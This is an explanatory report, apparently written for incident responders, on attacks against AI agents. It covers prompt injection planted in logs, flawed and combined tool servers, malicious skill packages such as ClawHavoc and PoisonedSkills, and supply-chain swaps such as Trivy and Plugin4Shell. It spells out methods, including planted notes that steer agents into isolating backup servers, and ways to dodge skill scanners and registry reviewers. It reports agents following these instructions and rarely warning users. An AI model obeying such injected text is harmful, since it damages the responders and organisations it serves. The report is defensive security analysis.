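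The researchers ran 180 trials on three test systems (a social network, a shop and a hotel-booking site) with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The agent chose the attacker's repair in 90 per cent of the trials. Another model scored the results, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked 20 of its decisions by hand. The hotel site was the hardest to attack, at 82 per cent, partly because it recorded only web addresses, whose encoding garbled the attacker's message.

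Shah's figure of 52.5 per cent for GPT-4o is much lower, but it includes only cases where the first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one. Shah also used prepared messages, while Pasquini and colleagues tailored theirs to the target and the alert.

In trials by Pasquini and colleagues, agents often added true details of their own to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the web server. A person reviewing the recommendation would find those details correct, which makes the rest easier to believe.

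In all three experiments, the injected text that worked resembled plausible work guidance. Pasquini and colleagues tried ten standard injection messages three times each, and none succeeded. The agent identified the text as malicious in more than half of those attempts. In Shah's tests, GPT-4o resisted an obvious attack in all five trials but gave in to one that cited a made-up procedure in all five. A team that tests its agent with a well-known phrase like "ignore previous instructions" will learn very little about whether the agent would follow bad advice that sounds like it came from a colleague.

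### Filters and rewritten logs

Cloud companies sell filters that inspect text for prompt injection before a model reads it. Shah ran all 32 attacks through several of these filters. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one, Google's Model Armor caught none, and an open-source classifier caught one and flagged a harmless record. Amazon's filter did not inspect tool results at all. The filters did detect the same messages when they appeared without the surrounding log format. Timestamps and error codes apparently make an injection look like ordinary operations text.

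Pasquini and colleagues took a different approach with a program called AIOpsShield. Before the agent goes into service, the program sends a marker word through every input of the website and finds where the word appears in the logs, which identifies the places an outsider can write to. After that, the program replaces any text in those places with a neutral label, such as a numbered user name, and always uses the same label for the same text. The researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, and every one failed.

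This suits an agent that repairs a broken website, because the repair seldom depends on a visitor's exact words, but a security investigation often does. An attempt to break into a database through a web form shows up in the text that AIOpsShield would remove. The agent could still count such requests and see that several contained the same text, and a person could look up the original, but the agent would not know what the intruder had tried. AIOpsShield also needs a regular structure that emails, memory dumps and malware lack. Rewriting can therefore protect a responder's agent when it answers some routine questions about logs, but it leaves much of the evidence unchanged.

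Better models should help. Pasquini and colleagues found GPT-4.1 somewhat harder to fool than GPT-4o, and the two Claude models resisted best in Shah's tests. None of these experiments covers the stronger commercial models released since spring 2026, so attacks may succeed much less often against them. Responders who run a model on their own machines, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2, cannot assume that results for the best commercial models apply to theirs.

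### Code that runs as the responder

A local server runs under the responder's account. According to Padilla, it inherits her file system and process environment (the settings a program receives when it starts, which often include access keys). A malicious local server can therefore read her case folder and copy her saved logins without deceiving the model, even while answering every search correctly. Codex's sandbox does not cover tool servers, so it would not stop this.

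The STDIO transport creates a further risk when a connection starts. The settings for a local server contain a command, which the harness runs to launch the server. The harness cannot check whether the program is a tool server before running the command, so a hostile command takes effect even if the connection then fails. This is harmless if the responder wrote the settings herself, but an outsider who can change them can run code on her computer. The outsider could change them through a settings file in a repository that she downloads, or by planting text that persuades the agent to edit its own configuration.

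People disagree about whether the protocol or the implementer is to blame for this. Those who blame the implementer argue that a local transport exists to start programs, that many other developer tools also run commands from a settings file, and that the product that accepts settings from strangers is in the best position to check them. Those who blame the protocol point out that many products build on the same design and code libraries. If each developer has to remember the check, some will forget it, whereas a safe default in the shared libraries would protect everyone.

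The second argument is stronger on prevention, but a product that lets a web page or a repository determine what it runs is still at fault. Neither side's fix would help a responder working on an incident at two in the morning. She is safest if she treats a tool server's settings as a program she is about to run.

A server built in good faith can also have faulty code. Yang and colleagues note that tool servers suffer from ordinary flaws such as command injection, in which a program passes outside text to the command line without checking it. In forensic work, that text may come from the intruder, who could give a malware file a name that doubles as a command. When the agent copies the name into a tool call to examine the file, a server with this flaw runs the command. The model would have followed no hostile instruction, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not prevent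 the attack.

A remote server keeps foreign code off the responder's workstation, but other people may be able to use it too. MCP makes its standard login method, OAuth, optional. Padilla points out that a server without a login will give its full list of tools to anyone on the internet who requests it. If such a server could search a company's security logs, an intruder could use it to search them as well.

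### How many public servers have flaws

For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and obtained source code for 14,353 of them. A scanner searched the code for patterns typical of eight classes of weakness and reported at least one serious weakness in 11.14 per cent of the servers.

Scanners of this kind often raise false alarms, so Kraishan checked 294 of the findings by hand and found that only 56 per cent were real. The rate was 79 per cent for servers that forward a user's login token to another service, but 17 per cent for command injection. After correcting for false alarms, about 7.6 per cent of the servers had a serious weakness, and most of those were network servers without a login. The hand check did not cover tool poisoning, so the census gives no corrected rate for hostile descriptions.

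The result is close to that of Hasan and colleagues, who found general vulnerabilities in 7.2 per cent of their 1,899 servers. The agreement may be partly coincidence, because the two studies counted different weaknesses. A responder also can't rely on a server's popularity, because Kraishan found that servers with more stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, were only slightly less likely to have a serious finding.

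Padilla tested live servers instead of reading their code. In July 2026 Padilla confirmed 640 servers on the public internet, probed 414 of them and found 68 flaws worth reporting, including ways to manipulate a database and to read files outside the permitted folder. Of the 414 servers, 91.8 per cent did not use OAuth, though not all of these were necessarily open to everyone, since a server can check an access key in another way. More worrying, Padilla counted 687 tools on the confirmed servers that could run shell commands without any access control.

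Outsiders can so far check only part of this, because 49 of the 68 reports were still confidential. Some of the evidence is also indirect. When one server took 11.9 seconds to reply instead of 0.3, Padilla inferred that it could be made to contact a cloud provider's internal service, which can hand out credentials, but a slow reply can have other causes. The sampled servers had all been left on the public internet, and many were short-lived, with 41.6 per cent of those present in one round gone three days later. A server from an established security vendor may be much better than these, but a responder has no reason to assume so from these rates.

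A server for security work can also fail in ways that a search for vulnerabilities would miss. Breitinger and colleagues connected a model to Autopsy, a widely used forensic program, through a tool server with 18 read-only functions. In some runs the model made up parameters for a tool call, and the server returned all the data unfiltered instead of reporting an error, which made the relevant entries hard to find. The server also returned every file as text, so the model could not view photographs, and this limitation helped an attacker.

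### When a server that reads meets a server that acts

Breitinger and colleagues used this set-up to show how much depends on what else the examiner connects. They placed a note in ordinary text on a disk image and had the small open model gemma-4-12b examine it.

A planted note could change the model's answer even when the read-only Autopsy server was the only one connected. The disk held two photographs of rhinoceroses, and the note, written to look like the output of a picture classifier, identified them as triceratops. When the examiner asked whether there were any pictures of rhinos, the model answered that there were none. It never received the pictures, so it could not check them against the note.

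For the next test, the examiner added a server that can write files, a natural addition because the Autopsy server cannot save notes. This time the planted note contained an instruction to create an error report in the examiner's working folder. It did not include the folder's location, which the suspect could not have known. The model found a writable folder by itself and created a file there describing the evidence as corrupt and unreliable.

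In the last test, the examiner connected a server that fetches web pages. The note contained an instruction to register the case at a web address before reporting, and the agent followed it even though the model's reasoning included the possibility that the note was an attack. A suspect who controlled that address would have learned that an examination was under way.

These were single runs with a small model, and Breitinger and colleagues do not present them as measurements. In other runs the attack often failed because the agent never opened the note, and larger models complied less often. But the tests do show what each extra server added. The Autopsy server was read-only throughout, but that did not limit the other servers, and the agent had the combined abilities of everything connected to it. Chu describes the general problem as harm from a combination of permitted actions, none of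 which is harmful by itself.

The responder in the build-server case has made a more powerful combination. Her log-search server can only read, and the endpoint server comes from the EDR vendor. Assume that both are honest and free of bugs. The intruder could then proceed as follows:

1. The intruder makes a few failed login attempts on the company's public website. The user name is worded like a note from the IT department, which blames the odd connections on the backup server and recommends isolating it.
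2. The agent searches the logs for suspicious logins, and the log-search server correctly returns these entries with the rest.
3. The model accepts the explanation, and the agent requests the isolation of the backup server.
4. The endpoint server checks the responder's credentials, which are valid, and disconnects the machine.

The company has now cut itself off from its backups, and the intruder is still connected. Without the endpoint server, the same entries could have led to a wrong report, but the responder would have had some time to question it.

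The agent would still be at some risk without the log-search server, because the endpoint server also returns text that an intruder can write, such as process names. The endpoint server can therefore both deliver a hostile message and act on it. However, an intruder can only use this route if they are already running programs on one of the company's machines, while anyone who can type into the company's login page can send a hostile message through the log-search server.

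Such a combination can also leak information. The agent has read a memory dump that may contain signing keys. If the volunteer's log-search server is hostile after all, a line in its description could get the agent to include strings from the dump in its searches, and the server could send them to an outsider. This could happen even if the forensic skill that extracted the strings worked exactly as described.

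Reviewing each server separately would miss these paths, because the danger depends on which servers share a session. The harness may still ask the responder to approve isolating the backup server, but she would see a request to a genuine tool from a vendor she trusts, with an explanation that the agent found in her own company's logs.

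## Skill packages and the rights they inherit

The memory-forensics skill in the build-server case has no account, password or permissions of its own. The agent carries out the skill's instructions with whatever access the responder has given the agent, which can include her shell, her files and any access keys stored in her environment.

ClawHub is the registry for OpenClaw, the agent that the bad Cline release installed. In February 2026, publishing a skill there required only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account, according to the security company Snyk (2026). ClawHub has since added automatic scanning.

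### What each part of a skill does, and when

Because an agent loads a skill in stages, its parts act at different times, and some of them never enter the prompt.

- The name and description act even before anyone installs the skill, in the registry's search, and later in the agent's choice of skills for a task. A description that claims to cover every kind of log and memory analysis could get a skill loaded in cases where the responder never meant to use it.
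- Once the agent has loaded the body of SKILL.md, it may follow the steps, run a command printed there or copy an example into code of its own.
- The agent can run a script without reading it first, so the model may have no chance to notice anything wrong.
- A reference document acts only when the agent opens it. If SKILL.md refers to an installation guide for machines that lack a certain program, a reviewer who tests the skill on a machine with that program will never see the guide used.
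- An outside address acts whenever the agent or a script fetches something from it, and its owner can change what it returns after a review. Snyk found that 2.9 per cent of ClawHub skills, and 21 per cent of its confirmed malicious samples, fetched and ran outside content in this way.

### Why text and code have to be judged together

*Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a presentation-editing skill with a reasonable-sounding instruction to back up the document after every change by running file_backup.py. The script uploads the file to an address that looks like an internal company service, as a real backup program might. Someone who read both the instruction and the script, and checked who owned the address, would find that the skill was sending every document to an unknown outside party.

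Attackers have split their attacks between text and code in several ways. In ClawHavoc, a campaign that the security company Koi (2026) found on ClawHub, the attack began under the "Prerequisites" heading in SKILL.md. Windows users got a link to a ZIP archive and the password to open it. The password protection kept antivirus scanners from inspecting the archive, which held a program that could record keystrokes. Mac users got a link to a page with a command to paste into the terminal. The command installed software that steals saved passwords, browser data and SSH keys. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026) describes the same use of an outside page, which kept the malicious code out of SKILL.md.

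Two other skills on ClawHub, for the betting site Polymarket, hid the attack in working code. Koi found a command in the search function, around line 180 of a script, that gave the attacker control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. A reviewer who read only the instructions or only the installation steps would have missed it.

A skill's text can also do harm without any hostile program. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, describes a skill called wake-up, presented as a "collective consciousness" for AI agents. Its instructions directed the agent to spread the skill, and the skill counted infections.

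Every skill that Snyk confirmed as malicious contained malicious code patterns, and 91 per cent also contained prompt injection. The absence of skills without malicious code may partly reflect how Snyk searched, since a skill that does harm only through misleading advice is harder to confirm as malicious.

### PoisonedSkills: hostile code in an example

Qu and colleagues call their attack PoisonedSkills. It depends on the way coding agents treat the code examples in a skill as the correct way to do a job, and it works without an explicit order to do harm:

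1. The attacker hides a few hostile lines in a code example or a settings template. An example for reading PDF files, for instance, might also send the computer's environment variables to an outside address.
2. The user requests a routine task, and the agent loads the skill.
3. The model copies the example, including the hostile lines, into the code it writes.
4. The agent runs that code with the user's rights.

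Security experts wrote 81 such skills by hand, and Claude Opus 4.6 expanded the set to 1,070. Qu and colleagues then asked eight combinations of agent and model to process a file with each skill, ending the request with "I need this done now."

| Agent and model | Refused | Wrote the hostile code without running it | Ran it | Technical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 11.1% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
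| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 81.9% | 14.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.0% | 7.2% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.4% | 11.2% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 56.4% | 6.4% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 8.5% | 1.5% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 27.4% | 7.8% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

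The paper's main result, a "bypass rate" of 11.6 to 33.5 per cent, counts both the cases where the agent ran the hostile code and those where it only wrote it. For a responder, the rate at which agents ran the code is the better measure of immediate harm. The paper's figure for Codex on this measure is too low, because 61 per cent of the Codex runs failed for technical reasons. Codex ran the hostile code in about 10 per cent of the runs that worked.

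Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 never carried out a plain instruction to run the same kinds of attack. Hidden instructions succeeded in 25 of 1,070 attempts. That rate is low for one task, but an attacker who publishes a popular skill can make many attempts.

The harness made a large difference. GLM-4.7 ran 26 of the payloads in Claude Code and 290 in OpenHands, an open-source agent that relied on the model's own caution. This matters to teams that run a GLM model on their own machines, as Hugging Face did with a newer version. In Qu and colleagues' table, Sonnet's total also rose, from 25 to 115, which suggests that the harness matters for a cautious model too. They conclude that it hardly does, because only five of the payloads that Sonnet refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands. Most of the increase must therefore come from code that Sonnet wrote in Claude Code but did not run.

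Only one payload, a nine-line script, ran with all three models in Claude Code. It added the attacker's address to the sources from which pip, the standard Python package installer, downloads software. The models treated this as ordinary set-up work. In a separate test, Codex made similar changes without breaking its sandbox rules, because writing settings files in a working folder is normal. Such a setting remains after the session ends, so a forensic library that the responder installs the following week could come from the attacker, even if she has deleted the skill by then.

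Anthropic acknowledged to the researchers that Claude Code treats a skill's content as instructions and has no separate permission prompt for it. The responder may still have to approve individual commands, but a command copied from a bad example looks like part of the task she requested.

The test started with the hostile skill already loaded, so it does not show how often a user would pick one. It also used only one form of request and models that are no longer the newest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the results, including its own. Two experts checked a tenth of these classifications and largely agreed with them.

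### A test with 2,826 malicious skills

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*. They took 471 Linux attack commands from a public collection that security teams use to test their defences. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description for every command, producing 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a "mandatory preflight", a check that the agent had to run before doing anything else.

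The researchers placed each file in a code repository and asked two agents, both set to approve every action automatically, to build a simple web app there. Across 5,629 completed runs, they counted Gemini CLI as exploited in 95.5 to 96.1 per cent and Qwen Code in 71.6 to 74.0 per cent. The lower figures come from a majority vote of three AI judges, and the higher ones are corrected counts that add clear promises the judges had missed. It made little difference which model had written the description.

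In this study, "exploited" means that the agent said it would run the command or reported having done so, so an agent that announced the command and then decided against it would still have counted. The researchers confirmed that the command was executed in only one of the 5,629 runs. They attribute this to the test's 120-second time limit and restrictive sandbox, which is plausible, but the real rate of execution remains unknown.

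The Qwen figure is also less certain than the Gemini one. One judge counted 22.4 per cent of the Qwen runs as exploited and another counted 94.8 per cent. A researcher who read a sample without seeing the judges' votes got 70.9 per cent overall, which supports the majority vote but depends on one person's reading.

Yang, Fu and colleagues consider their rates a lower bound, because a real attacker could use a subtler disguise. But parts of the set-up probably raised them. The agent received a request to read every file, review the available skills and "execute necessary steps non-interactively". The hostile text was also in a repository file, so the agent did not have to choose the skill by its description, as it would with an installed one. Gemini CLI with an older model wrote or ran hostile code in 14 per cent of the PoisonedSkills trials. The two tests used different models, requests and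 definitions of success, so neither rate measures the general risk of a malicious skill. The 2,826-skill test did not include Claude Code or Codex.

The agents identified the command as unsafe in only 1.99 per cent of all runs. When an attack failed, the agent had usually ignored the extra step or mentioned it without promising to run it. A team therefore can't count on an agent to warn them about a bad skill, even if the agent doesn't follow it. Qwen Code resisted commands that send data out much better than it resisted other kinds. For those commands, 38.5 per cent of its runs were counted as exploited, compared with 95.5 per cent for Gemini CLI.

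### How the text of a skill gets it found and chosen

A malicious skill must first reach the responder. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) used 100 real ClawHub skills to test how far changes to SKILL.md alone could help a skill do so, examining search, choice and approval separately.

Many registries rank skills by comparing a numerical representation of the user's query with one of the skill's text. A program searched for about 20 tokens to add to a skill's text that would bring the two representations closer. The added text could be near-nonsense, and for a travel skill it began "Translate Travel Navigator Language Skills Quiz". With a search model from OpenAI, the additions raised a skill's score in 86 per cent of cases and put it among the top three in its category in 56 per cent. The paper also reports a top-ten place in 80 per cent of cases, but that means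 less because each skill competed with only about 20 others.

ClawHub also ranks skills higher if they have more downloads. When the researchers included downloads in the score, an altered skill with an average number of them still beat the unaltered one in 74 per cent of cases. For brand-new skills, the altered version with no downloads won 94 per cent of comparisons at launch and 40 per cent an hour later. Downloads therefore give an established skill some protection, provided that they are real.

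The agent may then have to choose between similar skills. Saha and colleagues offered an agent two versions of the same skill, one with an extra sentence in its description. The sentence exaggerated what the skill could do, urged the agent to use it, or claimed that the skill was well maintained or secure. Four models chose the altered version in 77.6 per cent of trials on average, compared with about 50 per cent expected if they had no preference. An agent may therefore prefer a forensic skill because its description says it is trustworthy, even though anyone can write that.

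For the approval test, the researchers built a local copy of ClawHub's checks, which combine fixed rules, a language-model reviewer and VirusTotal. They added a malicious instruction to skills that had passed every check. When the instruction was stated plainly, the checks rated 68.2 per cent of the skills malicious and the rest suspicious. ClawHub blocks only skills rated malicious, so nearly a third would still have been available with a warning.

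Rewording the instruction in bland office language let 73.9 per cent of the skills avoid a malicious rating. Placing it after the first 10,000 characters let all of them avoid that rating, because the model reviewer read no further. The experiment does not show that an agent would have followed every reworded instruction. A registry can fix the cut-off by having its reviewer read the whole file, but bland wording is harder to deal with because legitimate skills use it too.

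### How many public skills are malicious

The share of skills found to be malicious varies about 75-fold across three studies. Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or 11.9 per cent. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh and confirmed 76 as malicious, or 1.9 per cent. Yang, Fu and colleagues cite an academic survey by Liu and colleagues that found 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16 per cent.

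| Count | Registry | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | Basis for the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | A researcher validated every finding |
| Koi, update of 16 February 2026 | ClawHub | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% | Continued scanning |
| Snyk, 5 February 2026 | ClawHub and skills.sh | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Automatic scan, then confirmation by a person |
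| Liu and colleagues | Community registries | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Confirmation from the skill's behaviour |

Koi's rate is high mainly because 335 of the 341 malicious skills it found belonged to ClawHavoc, a campaign that flooded a small registry with near-identical skills under different names. Without ClawHavoc, Koi would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24 per cent, which is close to the academic rate.

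The date matters because ClawHub was growing fast. Koi's count of malicious skills had more than doubled by 16 February, but their share fell because the registry had almost quadrupled. By May 2026 ClawHub held about 64,000 skills, according to Saha and colleagues. They also cite a news report that put ClawHavoc at 1,184 malicious skills. That total comes without the number of skills examined, so it can't be turned into a rate.

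Koi and Snyk examined much the same registry at about the same time, so their results probably differ mostly because they used different definitions and methods. Snyk's automatic scan found a critical security issue in 13.4 per cent of skills, slightly more than Koi's share. But Snyk counted a skill as malicious only after a person had confirmed it, and its staff reviewed hundreds of skills, not all 3,984, so its count of 76 is a minimum. ClawHub may also have removed some of the skills Koi reported by the time Snyk ran its scan.

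Snyk gives a far larger number in its headline, 1,467 "malicious payloads". According to the report, these are skills with any security flaw, including an access key that the author left in by mistake, which is a problem but not an attack on the user.

The survey by Liu and colleagues covered far more skills and required behavioural evidence. That requirement should reduce false positives, but it can miss a malicious skill that acts only under a particular condition or whose server was offline during the test.

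Malicious skills kept appearing after ClawHub introduced scanning. Unit 42 (2026), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five that the registry had not blocked between February and May. In August Zenity (2026), another security company, announced dozens more across public registries. Zenity launched its own scanning service in the same announcement, so it had a commercial reason to stress what other scanners had missed.

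A responder's chance of installing a malicious skill depends on which skills the registry shows her, so none of these rates measures it. In July 2026, one large registry listed malicious skills among its trending downloads.

### Paperclip: copied skills that later stole credentials

The registry was skills.sh, which the cloud company Vercel runs. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how, on 2 July, somebody copied the whole source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organisation with a similar name. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, still identical to the originals, and one already showed 2,264 installs.

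On 11 July the attacker added an installation guide in seven places. The guide described the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and included a command that downloaded disguised code from the attacker's server, ran it and deleted it. That day, the leading skill was eighth on the trending list, and six of the skills had a combined 46,600 listed installs.

The main skill files still described ordinary tasks. The agent opened the guide only when it had to install or start Paperclip, and several skills sent the agent to another skill that referred to the guide. Someone who read only the SKILL.md of their chosen skill would not have found the command.

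The downloaded code searched up to 127 locations on a Mac or Linux machine for SSH keys, cloud logins, database passwords and AI coding tool settings, and sent what it found to the attacker. A responder's workstation is likely to hold several of these.

By 2 August the skills showed more than 1.7 million installs in total, which indicates how popular they looked to people choosing a skill. Zenity Labs stresses that these are not unique users and does not know how many people were affected. The total combines the counts for many related skills, so one person who installed the whole set could be counted several times. It also includes installs from before 11 July, when the skills were still clean. Even later installs did no harm by themselves, since the agent still had to follow the guide or run the attacker's software.

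The same attacker also published two Python packages with similar malware. Other researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the malicious skills stayed up for about three weeks. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. One attacker's record is weak evidence for a general comparison, but the skills may have lasted longer because the registry's scanners look for malicious programs, and the skills instead contained an instruction to download one.

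### A forensics skill as a disguise

A request for administrator rights would look suspicious in a weather skill but not in a memory-forensics skill, because copying a computer's working memory normally requires them. There are also good reasons for a memory-forensics skill to download obscure tools, handle live malware and stop antivirus software from deleting a sample. A scanner that flags these actions will also flag legitimate forensic skills, and an analyst who has dismissed many false alarms may dismiss a real warning.

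The PoisonedSkills results suggest that this kind of technical disguise can also work on models. Of the 11 payloads that only Sonnet 4.6 ran in Claude Code, 10 posed as tools for managing servers and software environments. A malicious skill posing as a forensic tool would look just as ordinary on a responder's machine, and the responder would give it the evidence, so it would not need to search for it.

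None of the 341 skills on Koi's list has a name that sounds like a forensics or incident-response tool. The same is true of the eight malicious skills that Snyk found still online and the two AI tools whose users the Paperclip attacker targeted. The closest documented case is the fake security-scanning skills that Koi's February update mentions among the 824. Koi's own checker, Clawdex, is also a skill that users install from ClawHub, so users looking for protection there would have had to tell real security skills from fake ones.

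The lack of a known case is weak reassurance. Most of the attackers in these reports wanted many victims, so they chose subjects with broad appeal. On Koi's list, 111 skills posed as cryptocurrency tools and 57 as YouTube utilities. An intruder who wanted to follow one company's investigation would need only one responder to install a malicious skill, and a skill with so few users might never appear in a survey.

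## How an approved component is replaced after review

In the build-server case, a colleague installed the log-search server some months before the incident. Even if he had read all of its code first and found nothing wrong, the responder could still be running code that nobody on the team has read. His review would have covered only one version of the server. The agent runs whichever version its settings select when a session starts, and that may now be a different one.

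An attacker who replaces an approved component without triggering a new review inherits the trust the team gave the original. The attacker might move a version label to different code, exploit an agent that doesn't check its downloads, change a web page that the approved component refers to, or take over the publisher's account or release system.

### Trivy and the tags that moved

Trivy is a security scanner that teams run, often automatically in every build, to find known software vulnerabilities and passwords left in files by mistake. A responder might use it to check whether an intruder got in through an outdated library. In March 2026, attackers turned it into a program that stole its users' credentials.

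Many projects run Trivy through trivy-action, a ready-made build step on GitHub. They choose a version by its tag, a label that points to one saved state of the code. Anyone with enough rights over the action's repository can point the tag at different code, even though tags look permanent. A project that uses the tag then downloads the new code in its next build, even if its own files haven't changed.

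The attack took about three weeks:

1. In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub automation and took a privileged access token, according to Aqua Security, the company that maintains Trivy.
2. On 1 March the Trivy team disclosed the theft and replaced its credentials, but it did not cancel all the old ones at the same moment. The replacement took a few days, according to the vulnerability record at Mondoo, and the attackers could have used a token that still worked to read the new secrets.
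3. On 19 March, at about 17:43 UTC, the attackers pointed 76 of trivy-action's 77 tags at malicious code. They did the same to all seven tags of a companion step, setup-trivy.
4. At almost the same time they started the release of a malicious Trivy version, 0.69.4. They had copied an earlier genuine contribution and put a real contributor's name on it, as the timeline at ramimac.me shows. Trivy's own automated workflows then sent the release to several download channels.

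The malicious code read the memory of the process that runs a build, where it could find the build's secrets. On companies' own build machines, it also took SSH keys and cloud credentials. Snyk's *Trivy GitHub Actions Supply Chain Compromise* reports that 75 of 76 tags were moved and that the exposure lasted about 12 hours in total. The malicious 0.69.4 release was available for about three of those hours, according to the security company Fluid Attacks' copy of the advisory.

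On 22 March the attackers put two more malicious versions of Trivy, 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, on Docker Hub, a registry of ready-to-run software. Someone who had heard about the attack and wanted a fixed version could easily have chosen one of these because of its higher number, but the safe version was the older 0.69.3. The first advisories came out quickly, but Aqua took thirteen days to provide a useful level of detail, by the count of blog.stephane-robert.info.

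Damage from the Trivy attack, which Snyk attributes to a group called TeamPCP, also spread to other software. Wiz, a cloud security company, reports that the attackers used one of Aqua's automation accounts to add malicious workflows to several more repositories and steal their secrets. Five days after the tags moved, someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that many programs use to send requests to language models. LiteLLM's maintainers believed the attackers had got in through Trivy, which LiteLLM's build used as a scanner. A coding agent that reached its model through LiteLLM could therefore have picked up malware because of a scanner the agent's owner had never installed.

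A team that vets its components with a scanner has to vet the scanner too. Scanners often run in environments that contain secrets, and security staff are less likely to suspect a tool they recommended.

Projects that referred to trivy-action by its full commit identifier were safe from the moved tags. Git calculates this 40-character identifier from the saved content, so an attacker can't simply move it to different code as they can a tag.

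### Plugin4Shell, a pin that the agent did not check

Plugin marketplaces for coding agents use these identifiers too. A marketplace reviews a plugin and records the identifier of the version it approved, and the agent is supposed to install exactly that version. On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed a flaw in this process and named it Plugin4Shell. The flaw affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

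Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that all four agents asked Git for the pinned version but never checked which version they got. Because Git accepts several kinds of name in such a request, the owner of a plugin's repository could arrange the names so that a request for the approved version led to different code. The agent would install that code and report that the plugin was correctly pinned. Gemini CLI failed at a slightly different step, with the same result. The fix is to compare the version on disk with the pinned version after the download, and to stop if they differ.

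AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because the victim does not have to do anything. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace approves a new version and moves its pin, the agent downloads the plugin again and can receive the attacker's code instead of the version the marketplace just reviewed.

The attack works only if the attacker controls the plugin's repository and the hosting service allows the misleading name. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, AIR says that GitHub rejects such names, while Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers accept them. This applies to the form of the flaw in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. A plugin hosted on GitHub was therefore much harder to replace in this way than the phrase "zero-click" suggests.

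The limitation offers less protection during an incident. Many companies keep internal tools on their own Git server, and a security team may well keep its plugins there. An intruder who has reached the build server may also be able to reach the Git server, and could then replace the investigators' plugins without going through a public marketplace.

Copilot users have protection when a plugin comes from GitHub, but had no reported protection for plugins from other hosts. Constantin reports that Microsoft has shipped no fix, while GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has responded that its platform already blocks the names that the attack needs. Both are right about the facts. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* gives both positions, along with AIR's reply that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere.

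| Agent | Patch status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released 16 June 2026 | AIR says Anthropic confirmed the fix; the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | OpenAI's changelog lists the new check; AIR verified it on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix in the program itself found by 27 September | GitHub's block covers only repositories on its own platform |
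| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google is retiring the program |

The dates come from Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), which compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages on 27 September. A month later, Trent's *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (2026) still gave Copilot's status only as of the day of disclosure. Copilot users should check for a newer release before relying on the table.

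Help Net Security quotes AIR, a security vendor, as saying that customers of its own marketplace and filter were not affected, but AIR is the only source for that claim. There is better evidence for the flaw itself, because OpenAI's changelog for Codex includes a change called "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts". The working attacks AIR describes are its own demonstrations, not attacks on real users.

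Google directs Gemini CLI users to its newer agent, Antigravity, which has no plugin pinning of this kind. The same bypass therefore can't occur in Antigravity, but its users also lack the guarantee that the pin was supposed to provide.

### Instructions fetched after the review

A correctly checked pin would not have stopped AIR's earlier experiment, because the approved file never changed. AIR published a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to design a web page with Google's Stitch, and later changed a page that the skill linked to. AIR claimed that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, according to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026).

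*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) compares AIR's story with the file and the discussions on GitHub. The skill contained no malicious code, but the address it gave for the Stitch documentation belonged to AIR, not Google. Its opening steps directed the agent to consult that documentation, treat it as authoritative, and install anything missing without bothering the user. An honest author might write the same steps for a new product whose installation keeps changing.

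The experiment then went as follows:

1. AIR made its address lead to the genuine Stitch documentation, so anyone who followed the link during a review saw the right page.
2. It offered the skill to a popular collection on GitHub with about 36,000 stars. The collection's maintainers accepted it within a few days, and the skill then appeared under the collection's good name.
3. It advertised the skill on Instagram to reach people in marketing and design.
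4. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page behind the link with instructions of its own. These collected only the user's email address, but they could have had the agent download and run a program.

AIR says that every scanner it tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, rated the skill safe. The German article *Fake-Skill umgeht Scanner* attributes this to scanners examining the package but not what lies behind an outside link. That explanation is incomplete, because Gen Agent Trust Hub's scan report of 23 April, *brand-landingpage* (2026), lists the link and notes that the skill would install software. The scanner passed the installation as standard set-up because it mistook AIR's address for the vendor's. Checking the product's official address could have caught this mistake.

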